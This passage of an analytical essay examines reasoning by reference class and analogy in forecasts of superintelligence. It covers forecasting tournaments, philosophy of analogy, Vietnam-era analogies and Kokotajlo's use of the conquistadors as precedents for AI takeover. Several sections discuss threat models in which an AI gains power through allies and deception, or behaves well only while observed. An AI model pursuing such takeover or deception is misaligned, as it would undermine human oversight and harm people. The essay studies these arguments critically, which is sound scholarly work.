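All three forecasts start from observations, yet they disagree. Hanson's class has an advantage because contact is the event he wants to predict, whereas an uneaten star is only indirect evidence of which aliens might exist. But calling contact the obvious class is still a judgement. It groups Cortés's landing in Mexico with the arrival of rats on an island, and assumes that aliens belong with both even though they would have travelled farther than any earlier newcomer. Other readers of the exchange thought the stars deserved much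 more weight than Hanson gave them, since star-eating aliens within radio range would almost certainly have left visible gaps. Judging who is right requires an inside view of how such aliens would behave and what a telescope would detect.

### The case for dropping the term

By 2021 people were using "outside view" to mean far more than how often something happened in a class of past cases. Kokotajlo had earlier encouraged people to use the outside view much more than comes naturally, but he changed his mind after hearing how they applied this advice. He opens with someone's remark that nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff (the rise of artificial general intelligence to great power), so we must use outside views to understand one. Kokotajlo thinks this is exactly backwards, because the outside view would be much more useful if there had been many takeoffs to look at.

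He lists the things he had heard people call an outside view. Besides using reference classes, they include extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, and feeling that an idea is too weird to be true. One well-known model of when powerful AI will arrive appears both on this list and on his list of supposed inside views. He guesses that only about 20 per cent of uses of the term involved a reference class, and worries that the rest benefit from a scientific reputation that only reference class forecasting had earned. He recommends that people permanently stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and instead name the method they are using. He proposes the name "analogy" for an argument from a few loosely similar cases.

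A reviewer of the post praised its examples but rejected its ban on the term "outside view". The reviewer had found the distinction between inside and outside views very helpful in practice, and argued that people misuse words such as "truth" and "capitalism" too, but nobody wants to abolish them. "Tabooing" a word originally meant doing without it for a while to see what one meant by it. The reviewer thought the slogan "taboo the outside view" had mostly made conversations worse, and would have preferred advising people to consider a more specific term when they are about to say "outside view", and to ask others what they mean by it.

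Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by his stronger version. He thought the disagreement depended on what happens in real conversations. Some people had told him that the slogan helped, and he asked the reviewer for examples. Another commenter kept using both terms for a difference that seems real, between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms, without implying that either is better.

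In arguments about superintelligence, keeping the term "outside view" probably matters little, and it matters more that people answer Kokotajlo's questions about which reference class they are using and why it is the best one. "The outside view is that stronger parties conquer weaker ones" sounds like a statistic, but "I am comparing AI to three Iberian expeditions" is the same argument with the evidence stated. People still link to his post when they argue about AI, including in a December 2025 update to a model of AI timelines, a January 2026 discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a June 2026 essay against asking people for their "p(doom)", or probability of an AI catastrophe.

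### When forecasters compared their reasons

Skilled forecasters may not settle on a reference class even when they have months to talk. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has tested twice whether discussion brings them to agree. From June to October 2022 it ran a tournament on threats to humanity for specialists and for superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually accurate records. It rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments. At the end, the AI specialists still put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3 per cent, while the superforecasters put it at about 0.4 per cent, according to Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023).

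Alexander contrasts this with the questions about natural plagues. Centuries of records give a base rate of about 25 per cent per century, or 20 per cent for the rest of this one. Forecasters would lower that figure because medicine has improved, and they might lower it by different amounts, but they would all start from the same number, which they could not do for extinction by AI. The outcome may not show who was right either, because, as Alexander points out, survival until 2100 would be almost equally unsurprising on either forecast.

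The institute's follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), looked for the reasons behind the disagreement. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, its 22 participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. Half were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters and two of them specialists. The other half were "concerned" specialists referred by staff at Open Philanthropy (which funded the study) and by others in the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

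The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among sceptics and fell from 25 to 20 per cent among concerned participants. Some of the concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the attention AI risk was getting after GPT-4's release, rather than anything they had heard in the study. The final medians still differed by more than a hundredfold. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain this gap, since the groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

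The researchers also asked participants to find questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether an evaluation group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But participants expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

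Both groups used base rates mainly as starting points. The sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, which made rapid extinction seem unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened when more intelligent species arrived, particularly the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans came. These are different reference classes, and neither was a silly choice. The groups also divided over theory much as Hanson and Yudkowsky had. The concerned participants gave more weight to arguments with several steps of logic, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting.

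Part of the disagreement may be about when to change from one class to the other. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Someone who expects that to happen in four centuries can reasonably use ordinary history for the rest of this century. When the researchers asked how likely extinction or a large fall in population or well-being was within the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned.

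This explanation is incomplete. Both groups gave a probability of about 90 per cent that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, so they also disagreed about what would follow from such an AI. The study can't show how common either view is, since the researchers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), a journal article, presents the work as an exploration of the limits of such collaborations.

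### A test for telling a reference class from an analogy

After Kokotajlo published his post, Yudkowsky objected that people often say "reference class forecasting" when they are only drawing an analogy, and Kokotajlo added a note agreeing with him. Yudkowsky proposed calling an argument an analogy if the new case differs from the past examples more than those examples differ from each other. Under this rule, using past Christmas shopping trips to predict this year's is reference class forecasting, because this year's trip differs from last year's about as much as last year's did from the one before.

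The rule sounds calculable, so it is worth trying on the conquests that Kokotajlo used in his earlier post for AI Impacts, led by Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the ports of the Indian Ocean. The table compares these conquests with an imagined AI that takes power from humans. The answers in the last column are assumptions about one possible AI.

| Feature of the stronger party | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso | Future AI |
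|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a separate origin from the weaker party | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Was built by the weaker party | No | No | No | Yes |
| Is human | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can copy itself | No | No | No | Yes |
| Brings epidemic disease | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Faces a divided opponent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses local allies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knows the weaker party's language and records from the start | No | No | No | Yes |

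The distance between two cases is the number of rows in which their answers differ. Cortés and Pizarro have a distance of 0, and each has a distance of 1 from Afonso because their answers differ in the row about disease. The mean distance among the conquests is therefore 2/3, or 0.67. The AI differs from Cortés and Pizarro in six rows each and from Afonso in five, which gives a mean of 17/3, or 5.67. By Yudkowsky's rule, comparing the AI with these conquests is clearly an analogy.

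Changing one of the guesses about the AI makes little difference. If the AI spread a disease, its mean distance from the conquests would be 5.33, and if it had no human allies, the distance would be 6.67.

The result depends heavily on which features are compared. Suppose someone compares the four cases only on whether the stronger party faces a divided opponent, uses local allies, starts with few resources and has better technology. The answers are plausibly all "yes" for the three conquerors, and for an AI that begins on a few computers and recruits human helpers. Every distance is then 0, so the AI differs from the conquests no more than they differ from each other, and the same argument passes the test.

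Neither list is obviously the right one. The eight-feature list counts nearly the same fact twice, because a party built by its opponent can hardly have a separate origin. Without the row on separate origin, the AI's mean distance falls to 4.67. One could also raise the distance as high as one liked by adding rows on whether the newcomer eats or sleeps. The four-feature list contains only things that might help a small force win, so whoever draws it up has already decided what explains the conquests. If "was built by the weaker party" were added to those four, the AI would have a distance of 1 from every conquest, the conquests would still have a distance of 0 from each other, and the argument would fail again. Whether the conquests can serve as a reference class for the AI can therefore depend on whether one thinks a single feature belongs on the list.

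The rule is also easier to pass when the class contains very different cases. Suppose that a forecaster adds the arrival of the Black Death in Europe to the three conquests. On the original eight features, the plague bacterium could be coded "yes" for having a separate origin, copying itself, bringing epidemic disease and facing a divided opponent, and "no" for the other four. The mean distance among the examples rises from 0.67 to 2, and the AI's mean distance from them falls slightly, from 5.67 to 5.5. The argument still fails, but by less, even though adding a medieval epidemic does not make Cortés a better guide to AI. A forecaster who kept adding odd cases could eventually make the examples so different from each other that almost anything would fit among them.

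Passing the test would not be enough to justify a base rate. Under the barrel analogy in Yudkowsky's 2010 post, a base rate also needs many past cases, shaped by similar forces and selected in the same way as the new one. Kokotajlo used only three conquests and picked them because they had succeeded.

The test is still useful when someone presents a handful of striking cases as a statistic, because they have to list the features and defend them. But they can't calculate a base rate until they have decided which features matter, and that requires an explanation of why the conquests succeeded.

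## Testing whether an analogy is relevant

A forecaster defending a list of features has to show that those features influenced the outcome. Scientists face the same problem when they argue from one physical system to another, and their arguments are easier to judge because we now know how most turned out.

### Why a long list of similarities is not enough

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance between two things makes a further resemblance more probable, unless people know the first one is irrelevant. An example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows why that exception matters. If swan A is the same colour as swan B, and B is the same colour as C, then A is the same colour as C. The same rule holds for lines of the same length. Swans of the same colour usually gather in groups, but nobody would conclude from this resemblance that lines of the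 same length do too.

The swans are easy to reject because we already know that the similarity has nothing to do with flocking. Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, gives harder cases from the history of science. Early nineteenth-century physicists knew that heat moves from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid would, and many concluded that heat was a substance whose total amount never changes. By the middle of the century, James Joule and others had refuted this by showing that heat can be turned into work. Other physicists reasoned that light must travel through a medium, since sound and water waves do, but that medium turned out not to exist. Logic handbooks warn readers against "false analogy", but Norton points out that the warning would hardly have helped these physicists, whose analogies looked strong until someone discovered new facts.

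One traditional remedy is to require a causal connection between the shared feature and the predicted one. Norton thinks this is not enough, because the failed analogies meet the requirement too. The physicists who thought heat was a fluid had a causal explanation for why it flowed, but the explanation was false.

### Hesse on causes

The philosopher Mary Hesse made the causal requirement more precise in her 1966 book on models and analogies in science. She presents an analogy as a table with one column for the source case and one for the target. The rows show how the two cases resemble each other or differ, and the columns show how the features of each case are connected, usually as cause and effect.

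People who use analogies about AI often fill in the rows, which compare the two cases, but neglect the columns, which show how the facts within each case are connected. In the dog argument, one row compares owners, who far exceed dogs in ability, with a superintelligence, which would far exceed people. The source column also contains the outcome that owners look after their dogs. Anyone making the argument still has to explain how owners' superior ability leads to this care. Superior ability lets an owner pay for a vet but doesn't make her want to, so the similarity explains only part of the outcome.

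The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on analogy summarises Hesse's three conditions for a good analogical argument. First, the two cases must share some observable features. Second, the features within the source must be causally related "in some acceptable scientific sense", with no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation could hold in the target. Third, the target must not be known to lack a feature essential to the source. The heat analogy failed the third condition once Joule had shown that heat is not conserved, because the theory of fluid flow depends on the fluid being conserved.

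One of Hesse's examples, which Norton quotes in an early draft of his chapter, is the argument that because people live on the Earth, they also live on the moon. She says this argument is weak if features found only on the moon tend to prevent people from living there, and that it would be stronger for Venus, because Venus is more like the Earth. Venus is nearly the Earth's size, but its surface is hot enough to melt lead, and that one obstacle outweighs many similarities.

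Her conditions also exclude some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with "electrical fluid", including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the electrical fluid, so he suggested that it would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction to pointed metal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case to argue that a strong correlation can sometimes support an argument from analogy even when no causal link is known.

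Franklin could also test his guess, and he ended his argument with "Let the experiment be made." A forecaster who wants to rely on correlation for superintelligence would at least need many examples of relations between unequal parties in which the same features regularly accompanied the same outcome.

### Gentner on relations

The psychologist Dedre Gentner, whose definition of analogy gives priority to shared relations, also proposed a rule about which relations matter most. "The dog is furry" states an attribute of one thing, while "the owner feeds the dog" states a relation between two. "The owner feeds the dog because she enjoys its company" connects two relations. Under Gentner's systematicity principle, a relation that belongs to a connected system is more likely to carry over to the target than one that stands alone.

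Looking at connected relations tests the dog argument better than comparing abilities does. "Stronger parties feed weaker ones" is an isolated relation, and it carries over poorly to AI. The connected version is that owners feed their dogs because they enjoy the dogs' company and can have it only while the dogs are alive. For this version to apply to AI, a superintelligence would have to value something that only living people could provide.

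But a well-connected system may still be the wrong one. The Aztec argument can also be stated as a system in which the newcomers want gold, the local people have it, and the newcomers are stronger, so the newcomers take it. Both systems are about equally well connected, so the principle gives no reason to prefer either.

A forecaster also has to ask whether a shared feature helped to bring about the outcome or hindered it, because the structure of the comparison does not show this. For example, researchers have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple organisms might also live on Mars. Mars is very cold today but was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so Antarctica resembles present-day Mars more closely. By Gentner's principle, the argument should therefore be stronger for life there now than for life in the distant past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy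 objects that this is backwards, because cold makes life harder and the microbes survive in spite of it.

### Bartha and Norton on what licenses the inference

Paul Bartha, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, published a model in 2010 in which the arguer must first state how the shared features are linked to the outcome in the source case. The arguer must then give some reason to think the same kind of link could hold in the target case, and no known difference between the cases may break it. Bartha imagines an advocate presenting the analogy to a polite but moderately sceptical critic. The critic may attack any feature the stated link depends on, but can't object to differences in other features.

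The link can be causal, but it can also be a correlation, as with Franklin's lightning rod, or a mathematical proof. For example, of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. Someone might guess by analogy that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To test this analogy, Bartha would ask only whether any step in the proof about rectangles is known to fail in three dimensions, regardless of how else rectangles and boxes differ.

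John Norton agrees with Bartha that the links within each case matter more than the overall resemblance between the cases. He doubts that any general set of conditions can separate good analogies from bad ones. Philosophers add another condition each time they find a counterexample, and someone still has to judge how to balance the conditions. On Norton's account, only a particular fact that is true of both cases, which he calls the fact of analogy, can justify an analogical inference.

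Norton's simplest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light appear just beyond the edge of the sunlit part of the moon, then grow until they joined it. Mountain peaks on the Earth do the same at dawn, when they catch the sun while the plains below are still dark. Galileo concluded that the points were mountaintops and calculated that the highest rose about four miles. Norton thinks this inference is justified because straight rays of sunlight produce the pattern of light and dark on both bodies. Hardly any other resemblance between the Earth and the moon matters. Galileo could instead have used a person's head turning towards a lantern, which lights the tip of the nose before the rest of the face.

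Engineers treat analogies in much the same way, as the early draft explains with an example from fluid flow. A hot gas moving through a cool tube loses momentum through friction and heat to the walls. Engineers who accept the Reynolds analogy assume that these two losses are proportional and write f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St, the Stanton number, measures heat transfer. The formula is useful because friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer. Engineers tested it with measurements and found that it works roughly for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow.

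Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, accepts this account of Galileo but says that it leaves out many reasonable arguments. Often nobody knows the shared fact when the argument is made, and the analogy is meant to help find it. In the nineteenth century, some physicists suggested that atoms give off light at certain frequencies for the same reason that a tuning fork or a string produces certain notes. They had no independent evidence for this, but it led them to test whether the frequencies stood in whole-number ratios. The idea failed, but Bartha thinks it was plausible enough at the time to be worth investigating.

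In *Author's responses*, Norton (2020) replies that the physicists' inference was a fallacy because the fact they relied on was not true. He is asking what makes an inference good, not claiming that they should have known better. He grants that scientists may discover the relevant fact only at the end, or use a good analogy without being able to say why it works. He also agrees with almost everything in Bartha's paper and says that guidelines like Bartha's could be useful in practice.

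The two standards give different results for superintelligence. Under Norton's, an argument from dogs or Aztecs is good only if some fact covers both the source case and a future AI, and nobody can currently check whether one does. Under Bartha's, the argument may deserve attention if we can state the link in the source and have some reason to think it could hold for an AI. This standard is easier to meet, partly because a critic who knows little about future AI will find few differences between it and the source. Passing Bartha's test therefore seems enough to justify looking into an outcome, but it doesn't show how probable that outcome is.

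### A procedure in six steps

In practice, someone judging an analogy can combine these ideas in the following order.

1. Name the mechanism in the source case, meaning the causes that produced the outcome there.
2. List the conditions that the mechanism needed.
3. Check each condition in the target case, and write down whether it is present, absent or unknown.
4. Look for a relevant difference, meaning a difference between the two cases that affects the mechanism and so the conclusion. It may be something in the target that would block the outcome.
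5. Find other source cases that met the same conditions but had a different outcome.
6. State the strongest conclusion that is left.

The first four steps follow Hesse and Bartha, and also Norton, who insists on checking the facts. The fifth guards against looking only at successes, a mistake Geddes found in studies of economic growth. The sixth is included because an analogy may show that an outcome is possible even if it can't show that it is probable.

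The dark patches on the moon are a good test case. Observers once thought they were seas, and astronomers still call them *maria*, Latin for "seas". The argument was that the patches are large, smooth and low-lying, like the areas of the Earth that are filled with water.

On Earth, the mechanism is that rain and rivers run into low ground and the water stays liquid there. The table lists the conditions for this and what people could say about each at two dates.

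| Condition | The moon, as people could judge it in 1610 | The moon, as we know it now |
|---|---|---|
| There is low ground where water can collect | Apparently present | Present |
| Water arrives at least as fast as it is lost | Unknown | Absent |
| It is neither too hot nor too cold for liquid water | Unknown | Absent for most of the time |
| Air presses on the water enough to stop it boiling away | Nobody knew to ask | Absent |

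The moon's lack of air is clearly a relevant difference. Its smaller size is also relevant, though less obviously, because its weak gravity is a large part of why it has almost no air. For the fifth step, we can look at dry basins on Earth. Much of Death Valley in California lies below sea level, but it is usually dry because water evaporates there faster than streams can bring it. A careful person in 1610 could have worked out from dry basins that low ground alone does not produce a sea.

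In 1610, the most anyone could conclude was that the moon might have seas and that the question deserved investigation. We now know that the moon's dark patches are low ground without seas.

Galileo's inference that the moon has mountains and the inference that it has seas both relied on an analogy with the Earth. The first was sound and the second was not, so asking whether the moon is "like the Earth" would not have helped. We can only test whether an analogy is relevant to a particular conclusion.

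Like the observer in 1610, a forecaster of superintelligence will have to answer "unknown" to many of the questions at the third step, and may leave out a condition that later turns out to be decisive. The procedure can't supply missing facts. A physicist who applied it to heat in 1800 would probably have accepted that heat was a fluid. But the procedure does show which facts an argument depends on, and it stops the forecaster from treating an unknown condition as present without noticing.

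### The chimpanzee and the golden retriever

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, argued in 2024 that most analogies about AI risk do more harm than good. He had collected ten, including Stuart Russell's comparison of AI to a superior alien species invited to be our slaves, Geoffrey Hinton's to nuclear weapons, and Joe Carlsmith's to an engineered virus. He accepted that analogies can help explain an idea, but objected that people present them or hear them as arguments, and come away believing that somebody has a specific and credible model of how future AI will behave.

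Barnett also thought that people pick analogies for the image they evoke. On a podcast, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she had chosen a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid. He suspected that the retriever would have undermined her point. He accepted the chimpanzee as an example of how a carefully raised animal can turn out to be dangerous, but saw no reason to prefer it to the retriever as a picture of what AI will probably be like.

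Barnett distinguished three uses of an analogy: explaining a new concept, putting a picture in someone's head, and supplying an example from a reference class to estimate a base rate. He thought analogies used in the first two ways are generally bad arguments, even when they are good explanations. He considered the third use weak unless someone makes it rigorous by searching for all the relevant examples in the class, including those that evoke the wrong image.

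That demand would prevent the worst kind of selection, because someone who had to list every animal that people raise could not stop at the chimpanzee or the retriever. But even a complete list of those animals may be no more informative about AI than Hájek's odd class of four objects is about his height. Listing every case deals with bias in choosing from a class, but we still need the six steps to decide whether the class is relevant.

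### Replies to Barnett

Barnett wanted people to replace analogies with detailed arguments about AI itself. In contrast to the usual analogies, he expected AIs to develop inside human society, learn from human data, and face constant inspection and selection by people who want systems they can trust. He called this a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends", but admitted that he had made the description deliberately evocative.

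One critic replied that this was "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". Barnett had not set out a detailed model of how these AIs would work, and extending a trend assumes that the future will resemble the recent past in the ways that matter. A person who mentions chimpanzees at least makes the comparison explicit, so others can challenge it. The criticism is partly fair, because current AI systems are also a source case, and a superintelligence could differ from them in ways that affect the mechanism. For instance, people can inspect and select AI systems effectively only while they understand what the systems are doing. Still, Barnett can argue that future AI shares more of its causes with today's AI than with apes, and his critic did not show otherwise.

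Some people would argue that comparing AI to something familiar is more dangerous than comparing it to something strange. Someone who compares it to today's chatbots may become overconfident that present patterns will continue, whereas someone who compares it to aliens is more or less admitting ignorance. Barnett answered that the word "alien" brings its own assumptions, such as that the being shares no history or concepts with us and is bent on a single goal.

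Another suggestion was that a writer who offers an analogy should also name a plausible rival, then explain why the first is better or where AI falls between the two. The podcast had partly done this. The host raised the view that AI is a tool like Google Maps, and Cotra answered that programmers decided what Google Maps should do and then wrote it, whereas nobody designs a modern AI system's behaviour in that way. Barnett thought Google Maps was too weak a rival, because most well-informed optimists do not think of AI like that.

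His own pair, the chimpanzee and the golden retriever, is a better test. A chimpanzee's keepers can influence how it grows up, but they did not shape the inherited tendencies that make an adult chimpanzee dangerous. A golden retriever is gentle largely because people bred its ancestors over many generations. Choosing between the two animals therefore depends on whether training shapes an AI's basic tendencies, as breeding does, or only teaches good behaviour to a system whose tendencies come from somewhere else. Developers have far more control over an AI than a keeper has over a chimpanzee's inheritance, which favours the retriever. But they judge their systems mainly by what they can observe, and a capable AI might behave well under observation for reasons that would not last, which is closer to what Cotra feared. Researchers can study that question directly, without using either animal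 as an analogy.

A third reply is that an analogy may be meant to support only one narrow point. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and readers accept the comparison even though a field can't be tied in a knot. On this view, people should ask whether a comparison supports the speaker's point, rather than argue about whether AI is more like aliens or more like pets. Cotra's defenders said her point was only that appearances can deceive. Barnett agreed that they can, but asked for evidence that they do in the case of AI. The chimpanzee analogy can't provide that evidence, so he seems right to limit it to a claim about what is possible.

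### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers had to decide whether to send large numbers of American troops to fight in South Vietnam. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined the historical comparisons behind their decisions. Three were especially important.

- **Munich.** In 1938 Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and a much larger war began the following year. Officials took this to mean that they should resist aggression early.
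- **Korea.** In 1950 American troops went to defend South Korea against an invasion from the communist North. They saved the South, but China entered the war as they approached its border.
- **Dien Bien Phu.** In 1954 Vietnamese communist forces defeated a French garrison there, and France soon gave up the war.

Khong concludes that Korea had the most influence. He thinks it helps explain both why Johnson intervened and why he did so gradually, since Johnson's officials hoped to save another southern state without fighting China again.

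George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued that Korea differed from Vietnam in the ways that mattered, although both countries were in Asia and divided between a communist north and an anti-communist south. South Korea had had a fairly stable government and had faced an army that crossed a border, whereas South Vietnam's governments kept falling and many of the people fighting them already lived in the country. In terms of the six steps, American troops had succeeded in Korea because there was an invading army to push back over a line, and that condition was largely missing in South Vietnam. Ball thought the French defeat was a better guide.

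Khong uses research in psychology to explain why such objections had little effect. People tend to choose a past case for its surface resemblance to the present one, and then interpret new information to fit that case. Gentner reports that in memory experiments, people usually recalled earlier cases with similar surface features and often missed cases that shared deeper relations, although other researchers later disputed this. Khong rejects the alternative explanation that officials cited history only to justify what they had already decided about Vietnam, partly because they made these comparisons in private as well as in public.

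The episode suggests two signs that a person has chosen an analogy badly: they can describe the resemblance at length but can't say what caused the earlier outcome, or they examine only the unwelcome comparison. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, wrote a memorandum on whether France's experience was a useful analogy, and stressed how different America's position was. The analogy with Korea needed the same scrutiny. Barnett made a similar complaint about people who find the flaws in comparing AI to Google Maps but accept the chimpanzee analogy.

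Another bad sign is that the same case can support opposite lessons. An essay on metaphors for AI published by the Rockefeller Foundation describes the 1965 debate as one between people who saw another Munich and people who saw another Korea, meaning a quagmire to avoid. The officials Khong studied saw Korea mainly as a war that had saved the South. Both descriptions are accurate, because the war preserved South Korea but ended in a stalemate after heavy losses. Someone who says "this is another Korea" hasn't said which of those outcomes they expect, or why.

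The essay cites Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, whose book *Thinking in Time* is about how officials use history. It recommends stating openly how the present situation resembles the past one and, more importantly, how it differs. For Vietnam, a short list of differences would have included the unstable government and the fighters already inside the country. Ball had pointed out both by the autumn of 1964, months before Johnson sent the first combat troops.

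## Colonial conquest and contact between unequal societies

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk, Kokotajlo uses colonial history to argue that an AI that starts in one laboratory, with little money and few machines, could take over the world without becoming stronger than everyone else combined. He calls the opposite view, which some people assume, simplistic. His cases are a good first test of the six steps because historians have studied them closely and because other societies met the same Europeans and fared differently.

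### Three small forces

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, gives roughly these figures.

| Conquest | European force | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519–1521 | About 500 men under Cortés at first, and about 1,000 at the last siege | An empire of several million people, with over 200,000 in its capital | The capital fell within about two years |
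| Peru, from 1532 | 168 soldiers under Pizarro | The Inca empire, much bigger than the Aztec one | Spain had full control by 1572 |
| Indian Ocean, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 men under Afonso | Several rich states, some with more cannon than he had | Portugal held a chain of strategic ports |

Each of these campaigns met setbacks. Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace, then had to hurry to the coast to fight a Spanish force twice the size of his own, which the governor had sent to arrest him. He won and recruited the survivors. The people of the Aztec capital later drove him out with heavy losses, and he came back with a large army of local allies. Pizarro ambushed the Inca emperor at a meeting and ruled through him for months before killing him. Manco Inca, one of the puppet rulers who followed, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could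 not retake the Inca capital.

Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, stresses that the conquerors succeeded even though they knew little about the places they attacked and quarrelled among themselves. He thinks this makes takeover by a small AI less implausible than people sometimes suppose.

By his figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors fought in the last siege of the Aztec capital, against 80,000 to 300,000 on the Aztec side. Spaniards made up roughly one in 80 to one in 200 of the attackers, and the attacking army was between a quarter and two and a half times the size of the defending one. Cortés started with 500 men, but he won as part of a coalition that could match the empire.

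Kokotajlo makes much the same point in his talk, where he describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings in allies for the next battle, so a conqueror can start small. This refutes the claim that a conqueror must begin with more power than everyone else, but not the weaker claim that a conqueror must have the stronger side by the end. The three cases were also regional conquests. Cortés could draw on men and supplies from Spain's colonies, and nobody came from outside to rescue the Aztecs. An AI trying to take over the whole world would have no outside source of support.

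### Why they won

Steel, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but Kokotajlo argues that they gave the Spaniards only a limited advantage. Spanish guns took about two minutes to reload, and many of the men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. The historian Matthew Restall accepts that weapons mattered, but a SuperSummary study guide to his book quotes him as calling the idea that they explain everything "a modern manifestation of the old superiority myth".

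The Portuguese had their clearest advantage at sea. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* that Europeans had no general military superiority between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries. He attributes their dominance of the oceans largely to the fact that the strong states of Asia cared mostly about land. He adds that Europeans usually deferred to those states on land.

**Allies and political division.** Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* gives local people a much larger part than the traditional story does. Native and black allies vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and many native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards were important but secondary. The Incas had been fighting a civil war before Pizarro arrived. Afonso also found allies by taking sides in local conflicts.

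Kokotajlo asks why the Spaniards won, when they were divided too and an ambitious local ruler might have used them in the same way. Part of his answer is experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa. Alistair Hennessy, a historian at the University of Warwick, also credits the conquistadors' diplomatic and organisational skills, along with their technology, disease and the fragmented state of the societies they met. But the Tlaxcalans may have judged the situation sensibly in 1521. They wanted to destroy a powerful neighbour, and could hardly have known how many more Spaniards would follow or how many of their own people would die of disease.

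Deception mainly gained the Spanish conquerors access and time, and they still had to survive the fighting once people understood what they intended. Pizarro got near the Inca emperor by promising that he came in peace. Cortés presented himself as the envoy of a great king while he was defying that king's governor, and the Spaniards later broke the treaties that had won them their allies.

**Disease.** Smallpox reached Mexico during the war and killed people on both sides. Matthew Barnett, the critic of AI analogies, argued in response to Kokotajlo's post that disease did more than European arms to bring down the American empires, which would also explain why the Portuguese took only ports in Asia. Kokotajlo first added a caveat that such conquests might need a time of chaos. He withdrew it after reading three long histories, and points out that plague played no part in Afonso's success.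 Restall and Sharman give disease more weight. Restall puts it first among the five factors that he thinks together explain the conquest, and Sharman treats it as central in the Americas.

The size of the losses is uncertain because nobody counted the population in 1492. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) combines published estimates for the Americas to reach a total of about 60 million people, with an interquartile range of about 45 to 78 million. Their summary for the World Economic Forum, *European colonisation of the Americas might have caused global cooling* (2019), explains why earlier figures varied so much. Some scholars relied on colonial records made after epidemics had struck, which gave very low totals. Others made generous assumptions about death rates or the number of people who paid tribute, which gave very high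 ones.

Pruitt (2019), reporting the study for History.com, puts the loss at around 56 million people, or about 90 per cent. That figure includes deaths from war, slavery and other brutality as well as disease. A 90 per cent loss from the range above would mean between 40 and 70 million deaths.

Most of these people died after the Aztec and Inca capitals had fallen, so the total helps more to explain why Spanish rule lasted than how it began. The timing of particular epidemics matters more for the conquests themselves. Smallpox killed the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac in 1520, between Cortés's expulsion from the capital and his return. An epidemic probably also killed the Inca emperor whose sons then fought over the succession. If so, disease helped cause the political division that Pizarro exploited. It is therefore hard to say how much each factor contributed to the outcome.

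The historical record is also less favourable to the conquerors than Kokotajlo suggests. He writes that Afonso completed his plan by 1513, but Afonso failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, that year, and Portugal never shut other traders out of the Indian Ocean. When someone at his talk asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo thought of perhaps six to twelve parties that had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He added that the continent had no other great empires to attack. But Hennessy notes that nomadic and forest peoples there remained unconquered for centuries after the Aztecs and Incas fell, and a count of successes and failures would have to include Spain's attempts to subdue them.

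### Contacts that ended differently

Several societies faced Europeans with better weapons and kept their independence, at least for a long time.

| Society | What happened | What probably helped |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | It expelled the Portuguese in 1639. American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, and it then industrialised and ended the unequal treaties | A strong government, distance from Europe, and time to copy foreign technology |
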